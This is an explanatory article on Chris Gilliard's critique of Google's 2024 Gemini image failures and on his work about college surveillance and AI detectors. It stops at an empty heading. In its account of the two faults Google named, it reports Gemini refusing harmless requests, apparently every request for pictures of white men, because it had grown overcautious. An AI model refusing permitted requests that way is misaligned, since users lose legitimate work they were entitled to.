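# Chris Gilliard on Google's Gemini images and other generative AI products

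## What Google's Gemini drew in February 2024, and why

In February 2024 Google's chatbot, Gemini, produced historically false pictures of people. Users who asked for the Founding Fathers of the United States got pictures of Black and Asian men, and those who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got people of color in Wehrmacht uniforms. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for six months. Gemini is generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of existing material. The failure was in its image generator, which turns a written request into a picture.

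One of the critics was Chris Gilliard, an American writer and professor who studies surveillance and the role of race and class in technology. In *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* (2024), which The Atlantic published the following week, he argued that adding diversity to the output did not fix the underlying fault. *Chris Gilliard*, a profile from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, lists him as Professor of English at Macomb Community College and describes a project on how misunderstood mathematics gives predictive policing and hiring an illusion of fairness. When the essay appeared, he held a fellowship from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), and SSRC's *Chris Gilliard* mentions earlier writing for the New York Times, the Washington Post and Wired. He now co-directs the Critical Internet Studies Institute, according to the Electronic Privacy Information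 Center's page *Chris Gilliard*. Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, introduced him as the author of a forthcoming book, *Luxury Surveillance*, named after his term for tracking devices that people buy and regard as a benefit.

### How an image generator learns

An image generator learns patterns from its training data, a very large set of captioned pictures. Engineers usually add random visual noise to each picture and train the model to remove it, with the caption as a clue. After enough repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a new caption.

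A short request leaves most of the picture unspecified. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* uses the example "Generate a banana", which many different pictures would satisfy. The model still has to fill the whole frame, and it fills the gaps with whatever most often went with the word in its training data. "A doctor" likewise leaves sex, age and race open. If most photographs captioned "doctor" show white men, most of the drawn doctors will be white men, because the model has no separate record of who practices medicine to correct the skew. A setting called guidance, used in many image generators, can also increase the skew. It makes each picture match the wording of the request more closely but reduces variety, so a group that makes up a fifth of the photographs may appear in fewer than a fifth of the results.

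Albergotti (2024) noted in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* that critics had already faulted tools from OpenAI and other companies for drawing mostly white people in professional roles and Black people in stereotyped ones.

### From launch to pause to return

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature used the Imagen 2 model. Google's main announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, described filters against violent and sexual content and against pictures of named people, but did not mention any step to vary the ethnicity of the people drawn. Google renamed Bard as Gemini on 8 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024).

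The first post to draw wide attention came from a user on X who had asked for Australian, American, British and German women. All four requests returned women with darker skin. Google's Jack Krawczyk replied that such pictures were not in themselves incorrect, according to Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation*. This is fair, since women of every color live in all four countries, but the same defense does not work for requests with a historical subject. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, lists the historical subjects whose pictures spread furthest: the Founding Fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943.

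Users also reported refusals. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* reported that the newsletter Stratechery found Gemini seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that Elon Musk was among those who called Google "woke".

Google first apologized on Wednesday 21 February. In a statement reproduced by downes.ca, the company admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but defended the wide range of people in Gemini's pictures as generally a good thing for a product with users around the world. On Thursday it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* describes a test that morning in which Gemini produced no pictures, only a notice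 that work was under way.

Gemini resumed generating pictures of people on 28 August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3, as Axios reported that day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it had improved its testing, and it ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. Free accounts began to receive the feature only months later, as Li observed in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

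### The two faults Google named

The fullest account from inside the company is *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a blog post of 23 February 2024 by Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president for knowledge and information. Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature so that someone who asked for football players, or for a person walking a dog, would not get people of a single ethnicity. He added that someone who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have received exactly that.

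He then named two faults. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", which led to the images of soldiers and the Founding Fathers. The model also became "way more cautious than we intended" over time and treated harmless requests as sensitive, which led to the refusals. On this account, the two faults need separate repairs.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on 27 February about Gemini's text answers as well as its pictures. Albergotti printed the memo in full, and Google confirmed it. Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and conceded that they had "shown bias", a word Raghavan had not used. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more adversarial testing before release, but added nothing about the cause.

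### Prompt rewriting, with a worked example

Most outside explanations of the pictures rest on prompt rewriting, a hidden step in which a product changes or adds to the user's request before the model sees it. In a chatbot that can draw, the step works like this:

1. The user types a short request, such as "a doctor".
2. The chatbot's language model receives the request together with standing instructions from the company, which the user does not see.
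3. Following those instructions, the language model writes a longer description. It may add lighting, setting and style, and it may add an ethnicity or a sex.
4. The image model draws from the longer description.
5. The user sees the picture and, in many products, never sees the description.

One legitimate reason to expand a user's prompt is that a fuller description usually gives a better picture. It is also an easy way to change what a model draws without retraining it.

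The following numbers are invented. Suppose that, without added instructions, an image model draws 90 of every 100 doctors as white, and 98 of every 100 German soldiers of 1943. The company then adds a rule that if a request is for a person and names no ethnicity, one is inserted at random from a list of five (white, Black, East Asian, South Asian, Indigenous), and the model always draws the inserted ethnicity.

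| White figures per 100 pictures (invented) | No rule | Rule on every request | Rule on half of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A doctor" | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| "German soldier, 1943" | 98 | 20 | 59 |

With the rule on, one entry in five on the list is "white", so about 20 pictures in 100 show a white person, regardless of the training data or the facts about doctors or soldiers. The rule checks only whether the request is for a person and whether it names an ethnicity, so it treats the doctor and the soldier the same way. But "1943" and "German" already largely determine the soldier's ethnicity. Applying the rule to only half of all requests does not help much, since 41 soldiers in 100 would still not be white. The rule lacks a third check, for a time, place or office that already determines the answer, which is harder to write because it takes some knowledge of history. Raghavan described this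 gap, though he never said that a rule of this kind caused it.

The invented rule would also produce the kind of screenshot that drew news coverage. If the product draws four soldiers at a time and picks a word separately for each, the chance that none is white is 0.8 multiplied by itself four times, or about 41 percent. This would happen without any instruction to leave white people out. If the rule were removed, the product would again draw 90 white doctors, because the rule changed only the requests and not the model.

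### What Google confirmed and what users inferred

Google confirmed that it had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, that the tuning lacked exceptions, and that the model had grown too cautious. Raghavan used the word "tuning" throughout, which can mean training the model further or changing the instructions it is given. He did not write that Gemini added words to users' requests.

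That claim came from outside Google, and the evidence for it varied in quality. The most quoted item was a screenshot that Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, posted on X on 21 February. He had asked Gemini for leprechauns, and its reply described an "internal prompt modification" that might add words such as "diverse" or specify an ethnicity and a gender. The screenshot is suggestive but weak evidence, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own workings the same way it generates any other text, and they are often made up. Chatbots can also paraphrase instructions they have received, and a screenshot cannot show which happened here.

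Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) said Gemini "seems to do something similar" to a technique OpenAI introduced in July 2022, which added words such as "Black" or "female" to image requests without showing the user. In the Anchorage Daily News' *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), reprinted from the Washington Post, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, offered two possible explanations. Google might be adding ethnic terms to requests, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became a portrait of an Indigenous chef. Or it might be sorting the finished pictures and giving priority to those showing people with darker skin. The screenshots fit either explanation, and Google declined to answer the Post's questions.

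In a reporter's own test, also on downes.ca, the request for "an American woman", one of those that had started the dispute, returned images that included two white-looking women. Such mixed results are consistent with random insertion but not with a ban on white people.

The cause of the refusals is less clear. Platformer attributed them to rewritten requests, while Raghavan blamed a separate fault, excess caution. Raghavan's account is more plausible, because adding a word to a request changes the picture but gives no obvious reason to withhold it. Prompt rewriting is therefore still the most likely cause of the false historical pictures, but a doubtful cause of the refusals. In its public explanation, Google did not confirm that it caused either.

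### Demands for documents and the 2025 executive order

In a letter dated 28 February 2024, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, sent Google fifteen questions and demands for documents and gave it a month to reply (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). He asked whether Gemini inserted additional terms into requests and, if so, how users would learn of it. He also asked whether Google had found actual bias in its results or training data before it decided to alter anything. He treated this as a consumer protection issue because Google had promised "high-quality and accurate" information but, he alleged, had designed Gemini to put politics first. His evidence was weak for such a charge, since much of it consisted of news reports and posts on X, including one by Torba that Knudsen himself qualified with "if this post is accurate".

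Representative Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, later asked AI companies for all their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, on the theory that officials had pressed the companies to censor their systems. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* names sixteen recipients of his letters, including Google's parent, Alphabet.

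On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in which he cited a "major AI model" that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Trump named no company and left out the German soldiers, but the description matches Gemini, and Michigan Public (2025) traced the push for such a policy to the Gemini images. He wrote that the model did this because it "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Google had admitted, in milder words, to training the model to prioritize diversity, but had called the inaccuracy an accident.

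The order requires federal agencies to buy only large language models, the text systems behind chatbots, that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the facts are incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The binding part covers models that generate language, so it excludes image generators bought on their own. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's instructions of 11 December 2025, narrowed that gap by directing agencies to use the same guidance for image tools "where practicable". It also let agencies ask vendors for a model's standing instructions, which would normally contain any rewriting rule.

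Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and their approaches have differed. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, tightened the section on unbiased AI in its draft contract clause in June. But Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the final version, in effect since 19 October 2026, had mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers, though the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported a memo of 20 October that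 calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract terms. Vought's instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

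## Gilliard's argument that Google's diversity fix was cosmetic

Gilliard objected that Google's diversity fix was superficial, whereas Montana's attorney general and President Trump objected that Google had put diversity ahead of accuracy. In his essay, published in The Atlantic on 26 February 2024, four days after Google paused the feature, Gilliard begins by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to make fake images of Nazis. He answers, "Apparently so, according to the company." The question is fair, because an apology for "inaccuracies" implies that white soldiers would have been the correct output, even though a convincing picture of a white soldier in 1943 would also show a man who never existed.

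In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Google Gemini Presents a Past That Never Happened*, Gilliard wrote that Google might try to add "synthetic inclusion" to Gemini, which he defined as "a technological sheen of diversity". But he argued that neither the chatbot nor its training data "will ever comprehensively mirror reality". Instead, he wrote, the system turns product developers' priorities into "code that engages users", and it does not treat those users equally.

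Peter Biles, the Mind Matters editor who quoted the passage, took the "deeper problem" to be that AI is not a mind and so can never understand what it generates. That is Biles's own view, whereas Gilliard's complaint in the passage is about data and company priorities, and would apply even if AI understood its pictures.

Gilliard argues that any diversity Google adds is superficial, because training data never fully matches the world and the output follows priorities that developers set to engage users. Both premises are well supported, with some limits, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A road map leaves out most of the landscape and reflects its publisher's priorities, yet correcting the position of a bridge still improves it. Whether a diversity fix is cosmetic depends on how it changes the pictures, which researchers can measure.

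### How far the pictures depart from reality

Gilliard's claim about training data is hard to dispute as worded, because no finite collection of pictures could match the world comprehensively. The size and direction of the mismatch are more informative. Phan cites a study in which DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, drew white men 97 percent of the time for words like "CEO" and "director". In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) gave three widely available generative AI tools the same prompts several times each and tracked how much the results varied. The tools tended to reproduce conventional identities and stories, and when they did produce variety, it was often narrow. Gillespie designed the prompts to expose conventional assumptions, so his results show that the pattern exists but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

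A later audit, Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), measured the skew in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google calls Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestri tested the versions available on 28 January 2026. He asked for "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", adding only the word "photorealistic", and generated 400 pictures per phrase from each model. Software then classified the 3,200 faces.

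| Share of 1,600 pictures per model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The racial labels call for some caution because the classifier may have labeled some ambiguous faces as white. Balestri also measured skin tone on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). GPT's pictures clustered around 3.5, while Gemini's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1 depending on the phrase, darker than a figure of 96 percent white would suggest. He attributes part of the difference to blush and warm makeup on the women Gemini drew. Even so, although most people live in Asia, the classifier found no Asian faces in 1,600 pictures of a generic human being.

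These results are nearly the reverse of those from February 2024, when a request for a British or an Australian woman returned women with darker skin. Balestri used Google's developer interface, so any rewriting step in the consumer app may not have applied. Whatever Google did in 2024 to vary the people in Gemini's pictures had little visible effect on race in this later model. That fits Gilliard's description of diversity as a sheen, because a company can drop an added layer when it changes models.

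Image generators also get history wrong when researchers run the models without a company chatbot in between. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, used three openly available models (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell) to draw people doing 100 everyday activities in ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries. Each model made ten pictures for each activity and period, for a total of 30,000. Some pictures contained anachronisms, such as headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Automated checks flagged anachronisms in 20 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25 percent of its pictures of the 1930s. These rates are approximate, because the checks agreed with the majority of human judges only 75 percent of the time.

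White people were also generally overrepresented, though less so in pictures of the 21st century, and they were underrepresented in pictures of farming and religion. This finding is weaker, because the researchers had no historical records for most of the activities and used estimates from GPT-4o, a language model, as their standard. The requests also named no country, so it is unclear what racial mix would be accurate for "a person farming in the 17th century." The anachronisms are firmer evidence, because laptops did not exist anywhere in the 1930s. They show that a model can produce images that don't fit the date in a request even when no one has asked it for diversity.

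### Whose priorities the pictures follow

Google's account supports much of the second claim. The company defended the variety in Gemini's pictures by pointing to its users around the world. That is a commercial reason, but "engages" suggests designing a product to hold users' attention, which is different from serving customers in many countries. Gilliard said more about the business model later, when he wrote about wearable devices. A commenter under *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a post on the forum LessWrong, saw a more defensive motive, arguing that Google could expect complaints from the press and social media whatever Gemini produced, so it had to choose which complaints to risk.

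A company's published tests are another sign of its priorities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports human ratings in sixteen categories, including chart editing, infographics and doodles, but none covers the race or sex of the people drawn. Google DeepMind does some testing of this kind, since its page for a later model, Nano Banana 2, lists "representation" among the things it evaluates. But when Google moved its image editor to Nano Banana 2.1 in November 2026, it advertised more realistic images, more precise edits and cleaner text, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*.

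But much of what an image generator draws does not reflect anyone's priorities. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image drew men 99.2 percent of the time for "a human being" and women 72.5 percent of the time for "someone". A product team probably did not plan that. Google says the historically inaccurate images of soldiers were also an accident. The output therefore reflects developers' priorities, but also patterns in the data that they did not choose and side effects they did not foresee. Gilliard's wording, in which the system "translates" priorities into code, makes the process sound more controlled than it was.

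### Whether a fix can make the pictures more accurate

The most direct test of the conclusion came in July 2024, five months after the essay. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how adding a diversity instruction to a request affects historical accuracy. They could not test Gemini because Google had paused its pictures of people. They used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion instead.

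The researchers first built an answer key of 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each entry lists a historical event, a group of participants, and the races or sexes that were present and dominant in that group. A language model filled in the key from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93 percent of them correct. The researchers then requested pictures of each group in three ways: with no added instruction, with one of two diversity instructions, and with a diversity instruction plus relevant facts that a language model had looked up in Wikipedia. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups and compared the result with the key.

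| DALL-E 3, entries about race | Score for dominant groups | Score for groups present | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 77.4 | 64.9 | 19.0 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 72.3 | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| The same, plus retrieved facts | 78.2 | 68.6 | 15.0 |
| "Irrespective of their skin color or races" | 72.2 | 56.4 | 31.0 |
| The same, plus retrieved facts | 81.1 | 69.5 | 14.4 |

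The last column shows how many more racial groups appeared in the pictures than in the historical record, as a percentage of the seven possible groups. Zero would be a perfect match.

The scores for dominant groups understate the changes. For each picture, the score checks whether each of seven groups is correctly shown as dominant or not dominant. If one group dominated the real event and a different one dominates the picture, two of the seven checks fail and the picture still earns five sevenths, or 71 percent, so a score of 72 is close to total failure. If every event and every picture had exactly one dominant group, the scores would mean that DALL-E 3 got the right group in about 21 percent of pictures without any instruction, about 3 percent with a diversity instruction, and between 24 and 34 percent when it was also given the facts. These conversions are rough, since some events had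 several dominant groups, but they show how much accuracy fell and recovered better than the five-point drop in the score does.

The diversity instructions alone worked much as Gilliard's description would predict. They added more kinds of faces without improving historical accuracy, and usually reduced it. In 54.7 percent of the entries about race, the pictures became more diverse, and in nearly two thirds of those they also became less accurate. Wan and colleagues also told the language model to reason step by step before it wrote the request. This brought the racial scores back to roughly their starting level, but the model could correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event and still plan how to add women to follow the diversity instruction.

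With the facts added, the pictures were more accurate than those DALL-E 3 drew from the plain request. This improvement came entirely from rewording the request, without retraining the image model. Gemini's fault probably arose in the wording of requests too. So a surface fix can do more than change a product's appearance, even when the underlying data is flawed.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Wan and colleagues used the same search method to take both the answer key and the added facts from Wikipedia, which gave their fix an advantage. When the language model supplied facts from its own memory, the dominant-group scores were 80.0 and 77.1, one above the starting level and the other just below it. The researchers also never tested the facts without a diversity instruction, so the facts probably account for all of the gain. The results for sex are less reliable because two different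 models have a row of figures that match to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

For requests about the present, adding diversity can improve accuracy by itself. If a model draws no Asian people in 1,600 pictures of "a person", an instruction that produced even a few hundred would bring the pictures closer to the world's population. An instruction that made nine out of ten people Asian would overshoot, and adding diversity would be wrong for a request for a German soldier in 1943. Whether added diversity is cosmetic depends on the request, and Gilliard does not make that distinction in the passage.

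Secrecy is a separate problem. Shaw and Ye (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, called Google's "opaque imposition" of a diversity standard counterproductive. They built an alternative designed to confront users with other perspectives on their requests, and had 29 people compare it with three other designs, including one that imitated Gemini by producing "diverse" pictures. They concluded that diversity need not conflict with the user's intention. The study is small, but it suggests a form of inclusion that users can see and challenge, unlike a hidden rule.

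### What Google's newer models do

Google has since moved toward the kind of repair that Wan and colleagues proposed. It tested Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro), released in November 2025, with web search switched on. In the Google DeepMind model card, it wrote that the model uses real-world knowledge to produce "historically accurate scenes". Raisinghani (2026), in *Nano Banana 2*, likewise advertised the next model's "advanced world knowledge". In Google's category for educational factuality, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 1,169, against 1,050 for the model that Balestri tested. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer the newer model's picture about two times in three. The card still lists factuality among the model's limitations. A preference rating also doesn't measure how often the model draws the Founding Fathers correctly, and the card includes no figure for that.

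The best evidence for Gilliard's view from these newer models comes from a request unrelated to history. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* described a test that repeated the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the images showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some of the tool's aid-themed pictures also carried the logos of large charities. In an article about the Gemini scandal in The Elephant, the writers recalled that they had already documented white saviors and suffering Black and Brown people in pictures from another generator, Midjourney, in August 2023.

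The stereotype in these pictures lies in who gives help and who receives it. The pictures would still count as diverse by a simple tally of faces, since most of the people in them are Black. Wan and colleagues' scores would not detect the stereotype, and an instruction to include more groups would not correct it. Gillespie had found the same limit in 2024, when the tools' occasional variety left deeper assumptions in place.

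### Rival explanations

Some former Google employees blamed the company's culture. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed several for The Free Press who said that Google put diversity, equity and inclusion above excellence. One of them, Shaun Maguire, a partner at the company's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, called the pictures "a symptom of a larger cultural phenomenon", in remarks reprinted by The Washington Times (2024).

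Maguire and Gilliard both treat the pictures as a sign of something wrong inside Google, and both think a product reflects the priorities of the people who build it. Maguire thought the company was too committed to diversity, while Gilliard thought its commitment was shallow. Maguire had left Google's investment arm about five years before the launch, so he could describe the company's climate but not the decisions behind Gemini. OpenAI had also added ethnic terms to image requests in 2022, which makes it less likely that the cause was unique to Google. An essay in TIME rejected the related charge that work on ethical AI was to blame.

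Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, argued that Google had rushed the product. This fits the three weeks between the launch and the pause, and Pichai's promise of more testing before release. A tester could have found the fault by typing a few historical requests. Olson's explanation is compatible with Gilliard's point about priorities, because speed is a priority too. But it implies that a more careful company could have avoided the failure, while Gilliard wrote that neither the bot nor its data would "ever" match reality. Olson has the better case on the historically inaccurate soldiers, because four university researchers had a partial remedy within five months. More testing time, however, would not have made the model's default person less often white.

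Phan, whose view is closest to Gilliard's, says companies patch their products instead of rebuilding them because retraining is expensive and collecting better data can also do harm. Phan's example is an earlier attempt by Google to improve its facial recognition data, in which homeless people with dark skin received gift cards in exchange for their biometric data. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić's results support Phan's description of such patches as "brittle". When they told Stable Diffusion XL to produce photorealistic pictures, the share of its 17th-century scenes that looked like engravings fell only from 93 to 83 percent.

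Unlike Gilliard, Phan accepts that brittle fixes "are often all that we have", which makes them a poor tool rather than a merely cosmetic one. Phan also spends more time on the reaction, arguing that commentators who saw a plot against white people in a technical error were showing a "paranoid whiteness" that looks for evidence of its own victimhood, while real attacks on people of color who work in AI received less attention. This argument explains the uproar better than it explains the images, and someone could accept it and still think that Google had released a bad product.

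Others concluded that no single company should decide what a default person looks like, and that users should be able to choose among many competing models. They accept Gilliard's point about developers' priorities and want to reduce the influence of any one developer. That would help only if the competing models differed. In Balestri's audit, Google's model drew mostly women and OpenAI's drew mostly men, but both drew white people about 96 percent of the time. The three open models in De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić's study also generally overrepresented white people, so more competition among companies that train on similar pictures would probably not change that default.

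## Chatbots in colleges

Gilliard's interest in what computer systems leave out began years before image generators, when he was teaching at a community college in suburban Detroit that filtered its internet connection. Many of his students had no internet at home, so they did their research on campus. He told Navaroli that such filters blocked parts of the Bible, a June Jordan poem and Playboy's interview with Jimmy Carter, but that a determined user could still reach the material the college wanted to block. He campaigned against the policy and began to call the problem digital redlining, meaning unequal access to information and technology along lines of race and class.

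The term comes from housing. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew color-coded maps of large American cities to show where loans would be available, and the areas differed by race. Gilliard grew up two miles from 8 Mile, a road where he could see lending and investment stop on one side. He says he did not invent the term, and he believes Jathan Sadowski and Astra Taylor used it in an article before he did.

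In an essay reproduced on downes.ca, Gilliard and his colleague Hugh Culik describe a student they call Nina, who wants to write about revenge porn. On the college network, her search returns pages about a television drama called *Revenge* and nothing on her subject. No warning tells her that results are missing, so she concludes that there is little to say about the subject and picks another topic.

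Gilliard and Culik also compared colleges' acceptable-use policies, the rules for using a college's network. They read about 30 policies from community colleges, then interviewed information officers and widened the sample to 109 policies from across the range of American colleges. Research universities tended to treat the network as a place with many kinds of legitimate users, while colleges that emphasized job training treated it as a way to deliver information the school had chosen. This is reasonable evidence that types of college differ, and so indirect evidence of a difference by class. It is weaker evidence of a difference by race, and without published counts, readers cannot tell how large the difference between colleges was.

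A written policy also does not show what a filter blocks. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) gives examples of what schools blocked, including a NASA site and a picture of the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner that a Missouri pupil tried to open for a writing assignment.

In a 2017 column for EDUCAUSE Review, Gilliard used the term digital redlining to cover monitoring as well, such as software that predicts students' grades or suggests majors. The wider definition makes the term less precise, because blocking a website and predicting a grade do different kinds of harm. But it helps explain why, when ChatGPT arrived, he thought first about how colleges would watch their students.

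### The prediction of more surveillance

Gilliard and another academic, Pete Rorabaugh, made that case in *ChatGPT will lead colleges to increase student surveillance*, published in Slate in February 2023. They imagined a classroom in which one AI writes the lessons and assignments, a second secretly does the student's work, and a third checks whether the student did it. "Loop complete; no humans needed," they wrote, adding that this future was not inevitable.

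Gilliard and Rorabaugh predicted that colleges would respond to ChatGPT with more surveillance, as they had during the pandemic, when many adopted remote proctoring software that monitors students through their webcams during exams. Gilliard has criticized this software for making students show their faces and scan their rooms. He and Rorabaugh wanted colleges to instead teach writing as a process of thinking, so that the work behind an essay matters more than the finished text.

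Some teachers found monitoring useful. One told KQED it had helped keep her fifth graders focused, though she stressed that she already knew them from the year before. Gilliard told KQED that traditional testing misunderstands how people learn, because "learning is a very social activity". That is a good argument for changing many assignments, but a weaker one where a college has to certify that one person can do something alone, such as calculate a drug dose.

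### How colleges responded

The first part of the prediction came true within months. In spring 2023, Turnitin, whose plagiarism software is built into the systems students use to hand in work, added a detector that estimates whether a chatbot produced a piece of writing. Bogost (2023) reported that teachers could not opt out and that the detector was soon flagging large amounts of student work. Turnitin claimed to serve 15,000 institutions, so its decision affected a great many students.

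An AI detector's result is harder to check than a plagiarism match. Turnitin's older software compares an essay with a database and can show the teacher the matching passage, but a detector gives only an estimate based on patterns in the text. Temple University tested Turnitin's detector and found it "incredibly inaccurate", according to Fortune (2023). In the University of San Francisco's *How ChatGPT Bested Me and Worsted My Students*, a teacher describes accusing 20 students who had not cheated, then regrading every essay. One student described the fear of reading the accusing email. The teacher regretted spending so much time on "surveillance strategies".

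An early test and one class cannot show how often colleges accuse honest students today, but even a good detector produces false accusations. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which chatbots wrote 100, and the detector catches 80 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 900 honest essays, 9 of the 89 flagged essays are honest, or about one in ten. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, 45 of the 125 flagged essays are honest, or more than a third. A student's risk also grows with each essay. Someone who writes 40 honest essays over a degree, each with a 1 percent chance of a false flag, has about a one in three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

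The remote proctoring company Honorlock also markets webcam room checks and software that listens for phrases such as "Hey Siri" as a way to stop students from using ChatGPT in exams. Its *What is Cluely & How to Block It* also announced an arrangement that opens its platform to Utah's colleges and universities. First Things' *Cheating with ChatGPT* reported that universities were hiring the cheating-detection companies they had first used during Covid. That closely matches the prediction, although a magazine article and a vendor's marketing do not show how many colleges hired these companies.

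Many teachers instead returned to methods that collect very little data. In 2023, Fortune quoted a computer science teacher who made her introductory students write code by hand. In 2025, it described Kelly Gibson, an Oregon high school teacher who had replaced take-home essays with in-class writing and more spoken assessment. Hendrick writes in *The Death of the University Degree* that Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to require proctoring at all in-person exams, after 133 years of unsupervised exams. A professor at Cornell introduced oral exams.

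Gilliard and Rorabaugh were right that colleges would trust students less and supervise them more closely. Princeton's decision is the clearest sign of this. They were only partly right about the technology colleges would use, because a person watching an exam room does not produce the recordings and transcripts that Honorlock's software does.

Their alternative also carries a risk. If the process of writing counts, a teacher may ask to see it, and by August 2023 some professors had begun asking for documents' editing histories. A conversation about a draft and a log of every change can both show how a student thinks, but the log also lets the teacher inspect the student's private false starts.

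### Arizona State and the AI "students"

Gilliard discussed colleges again on a podcast recorded on 3 February 2024, three weeks before his Gemini essay, with hosts Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute. The episode, *Universities Anxiously Buy in to the Hype* (Bender and Hanna, 2024), covered Arizona State University's new agreement with OpenAI, which gave students and faculty access to a version of ChatGPT for large organizations. The university suggested it might use AI avatars as "study buddies" and offer personalized tutors in science and mathematics.

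Arizona State said such tools were "leveling the playing field". Gilliard thought the tools reflected a judgment about "what's good enough for certain students", and he doubted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would accept an AI therapist or diagnostician for himself. He and Culik had already used the phrase "good enough" about technology for community colleges. It is fair to ask whether a cheaper service for people with less money is good enough, but the answer depends on what they would otherwise get. A student with no tutor may reasonably want an imperfect one.

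Gilliard also worried about privacy, because students often explore intimate details of their lives in class and the university's announcement promised security without explaining what privacy would mean in practice. He doubted that students would give informed consent, partly because the people who introduce such systems often do not know how the data will later be used. Arizona State also planned to have faculty suggest uses for ChatGPT, and he said many of them would "brainstorm their way into their own firing". He thought composition teachers on short contracts were most at risk, but offered no figures.

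They also discussed Ferris State University in Michigan, which had announced that two AI "students", Ann and Fry, would enroll as freshmen. Gilliard objected to news reports that the bots would choose their own courses, since software does not pick courses out of interest. The university said it wanted insights into the college experience, but he pointed out that researchers already have established ways of asking students about that.

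Consent was the more serious problem. Researchers planned to put microphones in classrooms so the systems could pick up lectures and discussions, and the microphones would also capture everyone else in the room. Gilliard called this unsafe and noted that the project's partners included the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and Homeland Security. The list does not show that any of them would receive recordings, but a student deciding whether to speak in class would have good reason to ask whether they would.

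### The literacy argument and the Michigan study

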